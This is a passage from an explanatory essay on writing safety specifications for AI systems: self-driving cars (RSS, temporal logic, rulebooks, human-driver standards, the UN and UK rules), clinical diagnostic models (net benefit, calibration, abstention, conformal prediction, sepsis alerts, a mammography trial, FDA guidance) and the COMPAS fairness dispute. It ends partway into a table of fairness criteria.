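A car that avoids blame may do more harm. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) tested this on the planning software of a self-driving research car. They made two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one coming the wrong way down the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When the software treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite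 lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the software prioritised avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher expected speed.

Defenders of RSS can answer that a car can't control what others do, so a duty not to cause collisions is the most it can be sure of meeting. If every road user met that duty and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. The fifth rule also forbids a car from driving into an avoidable crash just because someone else would be at fault, but it doesn't help in this experiment, where swerving would cause another collision. RSS is a good account of how to avoid dangerous situations, but it is much less useful once a crash is certain.

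### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS covers only a small part of what drivers must do. Traffic law covers much more, and legislators have already agreed on it. To use it as a specification, engineers must put it in a form that software can check. Many use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for describing what happens over time. The main ones are G, for "at every moment from now on", and F, for "at some moment from now on".

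*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a rule that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Translated word for word, it becomes

G(red → F stopped)

This is precise, but no test could expose a violation of it, because F has no deadline. However many red lights a car has run, it might still stop at some later moment. A better translation says what the car must not do:

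G(red → ¬crossing)

At every moment, if the light is red, the car is not crossing the stop line. A single frame of video can now show a violation. Sometimes, though, a police officer waves traffic through a red light, so the formula needs an exception:

G((red ∧ ¬waved) → ¬crossing)

Exceptions take only a few words in a legal text, but each can add something that the car must recognise. An exception for police officers' gestures, for example, means that someone has to build a detector for them.

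Many rules also involve time limits. As *TR2MTL* (2024) explains, the basic version, linear temporal logic, can't express how long something may take. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic can. Suppose a driver has two seconds to restore a safe gap of 22 metres after another car cuts in (an invented rule, with the gap held fixed for simplicity):

G(gap < 22 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 22)

Whenever the gap is below 22 metres, it must be at least 22 metres again at some moment in the next two seconds.

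These logics can also grade how far a drive was from breaking a rule, or how badly it broke the rule. Engineers call this grade robustness. Suppose another car cuts in, and the gap, measured once a second, goes from 30 metres to 15, 19, 23 and 26. For a strict rule that the gap must always be at least 22 metres, the grade is the worst margin at any moment, 15 − 22 = −7, so the car broke the rule by 7 metres. For the rule with the time limit, F takes the best margin within its two seconds. The gap is back to 23 metres two seconds after the cut-in, so the car passes with one metre to spare.

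A grade like this lets planning software choose paths with more margin, and it helps engineers find near misses in recordings. But because only the worst moment counts, a car that is a metre too close for an instant gets the same grade as one that is a metre too close for an hour. The grades for different rules also have different units, so somebody has to decide how many metres of following distance should count the same as one km/h of speeding.

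Researchers have written formulas by hand for parts of the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including rules on safe distances, overtaking and junctions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers dual carriageways and evaluates its formulas on a public dataset. Translating the rules can also help uncover faults in the law. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks attached, and running several automata together to find rules that conflict.

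Traffic rules about lights, lines and speeds are easy to write as formal specifications because they refer to things people can measure. "Reasonable care" is harder to formalize because courts decide what it means one accident at a time, and its meaning changes with society. Esterle and colleagues describe traffic rules in general as fuzzy and not well defined. An engineer can replace "a sufficient distance" with "22 metres" to get an exact formula, but the law still requires a sufficient distance. If a court later decides that 22 metres was too close in heavy rain, a car that kept that distance will have broken the law even though it met its specification.

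### Ranking the rules

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule, such as when an obstacle blocks its lane and the only way past is across a solid line. If the specification joins all the rules with "and", every available path violates it, and the specification provides no basis for choosing one violation over another.

Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, designed "rulebooks" for this problem. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. If a speed limit rule gives 0 for compliance and 1 for anything else, a car that has to exceed the limit has no reason to keep the excess small. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that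 a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible.

The rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. For example, a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle must either hit it or cross a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line, provided nobody is coming the other way.

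A slower approach leaves more options. Censi and his co-authors compare four paths, where 1 marks a violation:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: crosses the line and passes wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: like c, but longer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

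They rank getting past the obstacle highest and a short path lowest. That makes option a the worst and puts c ahead of d. To choose between b and c, someone must also decide whether keeping to the lane matters more than leaving enough clearance. The car squeezes past if the lane comes first and crosses the line if clearance does. The planning software took these two paths around a stationary vehicle when the researchers swapped the order of the two rules.

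Censi and his co-authors deliberately left some pairs of rules unranked. A regulator could then fix the priorities that matter for safety and let manufacturers choose the rest. The company's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They thought that the only priority beyond discussion was putting human safety first.

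Under a strict ranking, if clearance outranks lane keeping and the car is still short of the required clearance, it should move a metre further over the line to gain even one more centimetre of clearance. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules the same rank and using a weighted sum of their scores, but then they have to choose the weights. In the nuTonomy experiments, changing one weight altered the path the car took when it had to change lanes near a junction.

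Rulebooks are harder to apply under uncertainty, because they rank outcomes and a car has to choose before it knows the outcome. If its software counted every tiny chance of a collision as a violation of the top rule, staying parked would nearly always rank best. The designers need to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, and they can't work that out from a ranking of outcomes alone.

### A good human driver as the standard

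A specification can also use a human driver as its standard. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, and its guidance includes a model of a careful and competent driver. The model assumes that when another vehicle cuts in, this driver notices the danger, takes a set time to react and then brakes. The system should avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. In effect, this is another formula, with a reaction time and a braking rate taken from human driving.

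This model is too simple to cover many situations. Neither it nor RSS can handle a busy roundabout, for example. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, object that both handle interactions among only one to three road users, and they cite studies that found such models inaccurate.

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving much more broadly, in cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. Its general standard is that automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record kept for the UN commission that drafts vehicle rules, the regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on duties placed on manufacturers. They must have a system for managing safety, monitor and report on their vehicles in service, and present a safety case, which is a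 structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is acceptably safe for its stated use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that vehicles must also record safety-relevant data for later oversight.

The UN's vehicle forum approved the text in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries that the regulation will count as adopted unless they object within six months. The British government expects it to take effect in early 2027.

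The regulation doesn't define a competent and careful driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed a clarification, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, using either a reference driver or a set of behaviours. Two companies could then meet the same requirement using quite different standards of driver. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a firmer definition: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This standard is demanding, and it refers to real people who can be found and tested.

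### Britain's ten principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when they decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The draft appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers. In shortened form, its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

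1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone in Great Britain
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
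10. take account of the territory where they operate

Nearly all of these are behaviour requirements, and an examiner could watch for most of them on a drive. But the sixth principle includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which nobody can observe by watching one car. Under the seventh, vehicles should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, children and others. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne call this wording weaker than the careful-and-competent standard it is meant to express. On the sixth, their firm asked the government to require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, where the draft only requires them to "seek" to do so.

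Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this for several reasons. Showing that a fleet meets such a target takes far more driving than small British trials can provide. The target also needs a benchmark, which is hard to set because risk varies between types of road, official statistics may not capture every collision, and some police forces have had trouble collecting data. And collision figures arrive too late, because ministers must decide whether to authorise a car before it has a record on British roads.

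These reasons are convincing for the decision to authorise a car, but less so for the years afterwards, when a large fleet could produce enough data. The Act names two outcomes, that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers must report on the fleet's performance every year, but the draft contains no figure to compare it with.

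The department also believes that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This may well be true, but it is an empirical claim. A car could pass every item on an examiner's list and still have a rare fault that no careful driver has, such as losing track of an object whenever its label changes.

Others argued that matching a careful human is too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired or drunk, and that the public might not accept it. One survey found that requiring self-driving cars to be safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. The RSS formula gives some support to a higher standard, since a machine may respond faster than a person, and a standard based on human behaviour doesn't require it to use that advantage.

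The department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms. Many of the behaviours that people listed as better driving were ones that others had listed as careful and competent driving. A stricter British rule would also go beyond the UN one and could delay cars that might save lives. One respondent worried that overcautious cars would provoke aggressive driving by other drivers. The first of these replies is the strongest, but it also counts against the chosen standard, because the department concedes that its own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

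The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports the standard and the choice to specify behaviours rather than numbers, and asks for more guidance on applying them. As of October 2026 the department was still analysing the responses and had not published its reply. Parliament must approve the final statement, which the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the government to present in 2027.

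### What end-to-end learning changes

The discussion so far fits a car with separate components for detecting objects and planning a path. In end-to-end driving, a single learned model takes in sensor data and produces a path or a steering command. Engineers may be unable to find the distance to the car ahead, or the rule that made their own car slow down, anywhere inside the model.

The RSS formula still applies, because it constrains the car's motion rather than its software. But a developer needs a second system to enforce it, one that measures gaps and speeds and can override the learned model. That system will have its own perception errors, so the proof still depends on its weakest assumption, that perception is accurate.

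Temporal logic still works for checking recordings, since its formulas refer to lights, lines and positions that another system or a person can label. Building the rules into the car is harder. A developer can penalise violations during training, which may make them rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Rulebooks lose the most usefulness with an end-to-end model, because they need several possible paths to compare and the model may produce only one. Its training examples then determine which rule it breaks when two conflict. If people in the recordings often cross a solid line to get around a parked van, the model may learn to do so too, though nobody has decided how much clearance justifies it. Testers would have to stage conflicts between two rules to find out which one the model follows.

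Comparison with a human driver needs the least adjustment, because an examiner can judge the car by how it drives. But good behaviour on a test drive is weaker evidence for a learned model than for a person, since models that behave alike on familiar roads can differ on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on human driving may also learn human faults. The tenth British principle partly addresses this: if developers use data from human drivers to show that a car is safe, the data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

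Zhang and colleagues propose that the benchmark should also be a learned model. They have used drones to record more than 7.5 million paths taken by road users, and want to train a model that gives the range of human behaviour in any situation. A developer could then check whether a car's driving falls within that range, for example between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This might cover the roundabouts that the older driver models can't handle, but it is still only a proposal. The model would also describe how people usually drive, which is a lower standard than careful driving. To set the higher standard, someone would first have to remove careless drivers from the data, and drone footage doesn't show which drivers are looking at their phones.

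## Specifying safe diagnosis

To specify a safe diagnostic model, a clinic has to decide how many needless tests or treatments it would accept to find one more sick patient. Much of the rest of the specification depends on that number. The clinic can't require a model that never misses a disease, because a model could only be sure of that by flagging everyone. It also has no distance to measure, unlike engineers, who can state a safe gap between two cars in metres.

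### From harm to a threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let G be the gain from treating someone who has it, H the harm from treating someone who doesn't, and r the patient's risk of having it. Treatment is worthwhile when rG is greater than (1 − r)H. *Decision curve analysis revisited* turns this into a threshold probability, the risk above which the doctor should act:

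p = H/(H + G)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the risk threshold for the procedure is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If missing a cancer is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 5%.

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare models using this threshold. Their measure is called net benefit:

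net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of sick patients the model flags, FP is the number of healthy patients it flags, and n is the total number of patients. The last fraction equals H/G, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as sick patients found. Four false alarms cancel out one sick patient found at a threshold of 20%, and nineteen do at 5%. Doctors can then compare the model with treating everyone and treating nobody over a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains how to read the graph of this comparison.

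Take 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Model B has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 90 | 75 | 100 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 | 900 |
| Net benefit at p = 5% | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0 |
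| Net benefit at p = 20% | 0.045 | 0.064 | −0.125 |

Treating nobody always scores zero. Model B's score of 0.064 at the 20% threshold means that using it is as good as finding 64 sick patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms.

Model A finds 15 more sick patients than model B but raises 135 more false alarms, or nine for each extra patient found. Anyone who would accept more than nine false alarms to find one more sick patient should choose A, and anyone who would accept only fewer should choose B. More data on the two models won't settle the choice, because people disagree about how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a missed illness. Choosing by accuracy would mean choosing B, at 93% to A's 81%, however many false alarms a person would accept.

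The threshold varies between doctors and between patients, so a hospital that sets one threshold for everybody will act against some patients' wishes. It could instead specify a range of thresholds and require the model to have a higher net benefit than the alternatives at every threshold in it. Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight, so it doesn't capture alarm fatigue. A limit on false alarms therefore has to be a separate requirement.

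### Calibration as a safety property

Models A and B either flag a patient or don't. Most models instead give a score, which a doctor can compare with a threshold only if it is calibrated. If a model reports half the true risk, a doctor who intends to act at 10% will do nothing for patients whose real risk is between 10% and 20%.

The most common measure of a diagnostic model, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't detect miscalibration. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUC. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. The one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from those two facts alone,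 but could by comparing the models' net benefit at the doctor's own threshold.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in an early outside evaluation, gives scores from 0 to 100 that are easy to mistake for percentages. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues studied the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, and note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The cut-off with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9, and about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis.

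Hospitals also can't simply copy each other's cut-offs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) calculated the cut-off score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems, and it was 14 at one and 37 at another. If the first had used the second's cut-off, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. Some of this spread may come from differences between patients, since even a calibrated model needs a lower cut-off where cases are harder to recognise. Either way, a requirement should specify a risk or a sensitivity, and each hospital should work out which score achieves it.

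### When the model should hand over

A model can abstain, which means passing the patient to a person instead of deciding the case itself. The same judgement about harm helps determine when it should.

Suppose again that missing a cancer does four units of harm and a needless procedure does one. Sending the patient to a specialist counts as 0.4 units of harm, for the specialist's time and the delay, and the specialist is always right. These numbers are invented, and the assumption about the specialist is generous. For a patient with risk r, the expected harm is 4r from doing nothing and 1 − r from the procedure. Both exceed 0.4 when the risk is between 10% and 60%, so in that range the specialist is the least harmful option. If sending the patient to a specialist counted as twice as much harm, that range would disappear and the model would decide every case.

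This rule depends on calibrated scores, and it can't catch every case that needs human review. A model may give a confident score, such as a 2% chance of disease, to a patient unlike anyone in its training data. The specification therefore also needs to require review based on the input, such as when a scan is blurred, a patient is younger than the device label allows, or a test is missing.

The second Epic model has a trigger of this kind. Its developer advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count isn't available. In the four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that time, and Wong and his co-authors left them out of their analysis. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, a sensitivity of 60% therefore means detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases.

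Abstaining on hard cases is often sensible, but a developer can make a model look better by having it abstain more. To prevent this, a specification can limit how often the model abstains and require the developer to report results both for all patients and for those whose cases the model decided. It should also name who reviews the remaining cases and set a deadline for the review.

### Conformal prediction

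Conformal prediction is one way to decide when a model should abstain. It turns the model's scores into a list of possible diagnoses that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For example, a clinic might choose a rate of 90% for a model that classifies skin lesions.

1. The clinic collects 99 lesions with confirmed diagnoses that the developer didn't use in training.
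2. For each lesion, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis from one. A large result means the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

If the model gives a patient a 62% probability of a harmless mole, 30% of melanoma and 8% of a wart, the list contains the mole and the melanoma, and a dermatologist should review the case. If the list has only one entry, the clinic might accept the model's answer.

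The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her result is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. The guarantee can fail if the population changes, for example because the clinic buys a new camera.

The 90% is also an average over all patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have harmless lesions and 100 have melanoma. The lists might contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the patients with harmless lesions and 45 of those with melanoma. That is 90% of all patients, as promised, but 55 of the 100 melanoma patients get a list without melanoma on it.

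The guarantee also does not apply to the patients whom the model diagnoses without a dermatologist. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients get a list of two diagnoses that always includes the right one, and the other half get a single diagnosis and see no dermatologist. All 100 errors then fall in the second group, so the model is wrong about 20% of those patients.

A clinic can partly fix the first problem by setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only confirmed cases of that disease. It could do the same for patients with darker skin, or for each type of camera. It needs at least nine confirmed cases in each group to guarantee 90%, and at least 99 to guarantee 99%. Samples this small tend to produce long lists, and there may not be even that many confirmed cases of a rare disease. Without further assumptions, a method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient only if its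 lists are too long to be useful.

### Testing the sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the first evaluation of Epic's model at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.63, well below what the developer had reported. It also compared the alerts with what doctors were already doing. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time. For most of the others, the alert either never came or added little to what doctors already knew.

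Measured by net benefit, the alert helps only doctors whose threshold for acting is a sepsis risk between about 5% and 12%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, as did about 5% of the unflagged ones. A doctor who would act only above 12% should therefore ignore the alert, and one who would act even below 5% should act on every patient. A threshold between the two may be reasonable for a quick second look by a nurse but too low for strong antibiotics.

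Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher cut-off with fewer false alarms would suit attending physicians and nurses. That is a fair point, but a higher cut-off would also have missed even more cases. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes.

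Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, in 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version was better at every site:

| At a sensitivity of 60% | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (all cut-offs) | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

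Depending on the site, the new version also flagged sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting it. These are substantial improvements, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

The results look worse when counted per alert than per patient. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a patient counts as found if any score crosses the cut-off before sepsis begins. To find one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

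Dutta and colleagues ran the second version without showing its scores to clinicians, then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. Depending on the definition, there were between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The model would meet a requirement of an AUC of at least 0.9 under only one of the three definitions. When the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC under one definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis at these hospitals may therefore have come from patients whom doctors were already worried about. At Wong's four sites, a similar check lowered the AUC only slightly.

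None of these studies shows whether the alerts helped anyone. Wong and his co-authors write that their study was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as mortality, and the alerts may also have changed which patients doctors tested and treated. Evaluating the model can show that an alert was correct and early, but not whether a nurse read it, a doctor acted on it, or the patient lived because of it.

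### A trial of the whole care pathway

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a care pathway directly by randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its estimate of risk, so at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist.

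The main requirement concerned interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers wanted to show that the rate of these cancers was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's detection and workload figures.

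| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less screen reading. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The pathway met its requirement because the upper bound is below the limit of 1.20. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, since its data are also compatible with no change or a modest increase, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but the researchers report this only descriptively.

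The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of screening with AI. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and both kinds raise sensitivity. The rise was in invasive cancers rather than cancers still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were harmless. The rate of interval cancers is a better measure of benefit than sensitivity, but it is still a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

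MASAI gives good evidence about one way of using AI in one screening programme. Two other prospective studies covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* tested different arrangements. In one, software replaced one of two radiologists, and the remaining radiologist and the software found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. In the other, conducted in South Korea, software assisted a single radiologist, and detection rose by about 14%. The review pools all three results but recommends against using the pooled figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

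A test of the model alone wouldn't have shown how radiologists behave when the software rates a mammogram low-risk and no colleague will check it. But a pathway trial can't replace tests of the model. A hospital with different machines can't learn from MASAI whether the software works on its images. The trial also took years. Women joined in 2021 and 2022, the main result appeared in January 2026, and a developer may have released several new versions in between. A practical specification would require at least one trial of the pathway, then repeated checks of the model at each site and after each update, to show that the conditions of the trial still hold.

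### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has authorised roughly 1,450 devices that use AI, according to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on the evidence that makers of such devices should submit, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). To validate a device's performance, it recommends that manufacturers:

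- keep the test data away from the developers, and generally collect them at different sites from the training data. Three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
- explain how they established each patient's true condition and, where clinicians judged it, how much those clinicians disagreed
- set clinically justified criteria for success before the study begins, and include enough patients to test them
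- report results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, because a good overall result can hide a poor one for some patients
- test how well the model copes with foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, where the risk warrants it
- record which version of the model they tested, and how it differs from the version they will sell

The agency also wants evidence about the "human-device team" when a clinician makes the final decision. For software that helps doctors interpret images, this usually means a reader study, in which clinicians read scans with and without the software. Reader studies cover more of the pathway than a test of the model alone, but they don't track patients' outcomes. The draft allows for studies that do, but doesn't call for them in every case.

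The FDA sets no general minimum for sensitivity or threshold for action. Manufacturers propose their own criteria and have to justify them. This is sensible given how much the harms differ between diseases, but it means a company makes the first judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

The guidance is not binding, and it appears to still be a draft as of October 2026. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). Taylor (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the following year (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency has meanwhile withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

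### Diagnostic language models

A language model that discusses symptoms with a patient is harder to specify than a sepsis alert. It produces text instead of a score, so there may be nothing to compare with a threshold. It has no fixed list of diagnoses, and two wordings of the same complaint may get different answers. The Congressional Research Service also notes that such models can generate false content, and that developers may have trained them on data that outsiders cannot inspect.

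As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind these models. In March it gave a "breakthrough" designation to one such product, an application for patients from RecovryAI. The designation makes a product eligible for faster review but doesn't permit its sale.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". This resembles how societies license doctors, by checking whether candidates can do the tasks the job requires. Some people have gone further and suggested regulating such systems more like health care providers than devices.

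Competencies suit a system with open-ended output because an examiner can judge how it handles a case without a score. But a medical exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor must know. It works for people partly because someone who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones. A language model might diagnose a rare disorder correctly and then miss a heart attack because the patient described it in slang. Its exam would need many more cases, in many wordings, and would have to be repeated whenever the developer changed the model.

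The older tools still apply wherever the conversation leads to a definite decision. If the model can either send a patient to an emergency department or advise them to wait, a tester can count the patients it wrongly sent and those it wrongly told to wait, and calculate net benefit. A specification can also require the model to abstain, such as by referring any patient with crushing chest pain to emergency care in its first reply, however the patient words the complaint. These requirements cover only the decisions someone thought to list, and much of the appeal of a language model is that patients can also ask it about things nobody listed.

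It is also unclear which products the rules will cover. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device, under conditions that include clinicians being able to review the basis for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026 and, according to Mondaq, no longer considers how urgent the decision is or how likely clinicians are to defer to the software. Both matter for safety, because a doctor with two minutes to decide will probably follow the advice without checking it.

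## Specifying fair treatment

A model can meet its overall requirements and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Ruling this out requires specifying which quantity should be equal between which groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, Northpointe, publicly disagreed over whether COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. They agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones had to be equal.

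### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the numbers came from. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the tool to decide whom to release. They then looked for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. COMPAS labels scores of one to four as low, and the reporters counted everything from five upwards as higher risk. These are the results for the Black and white defendants with two full years of records:

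| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica measured the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had marked as higher risk. That share was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe measured the share of people marked as higher risk who had a new arrest. That share was similar for the two groups, and slightly higher for Black defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirms both findings on the same data. She also finds that age, sex, criminal record and the current charge explain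 part of the gap in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjusting for these factors, and 1.7 times as high afterwards.

Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's tests made the score look less accurate than it was. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the reporters included people with less than two years of records because this test could use them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a more serious problem. ProPublica applied its cut-off date only to people without a new arrest, so the two-year files contain too many people with one. This inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, since the first is calculated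 only among people without a new arrest and the second only among people with one.

### Five criteria

Researchers have since turned the complaints behind this dispute, and several others, into formal criteria. Five of them come up repeatedly:

| Criterion | What must be the same across groups | The complaint it answers | COMPAS in Broward County |
|---|---|---|---|
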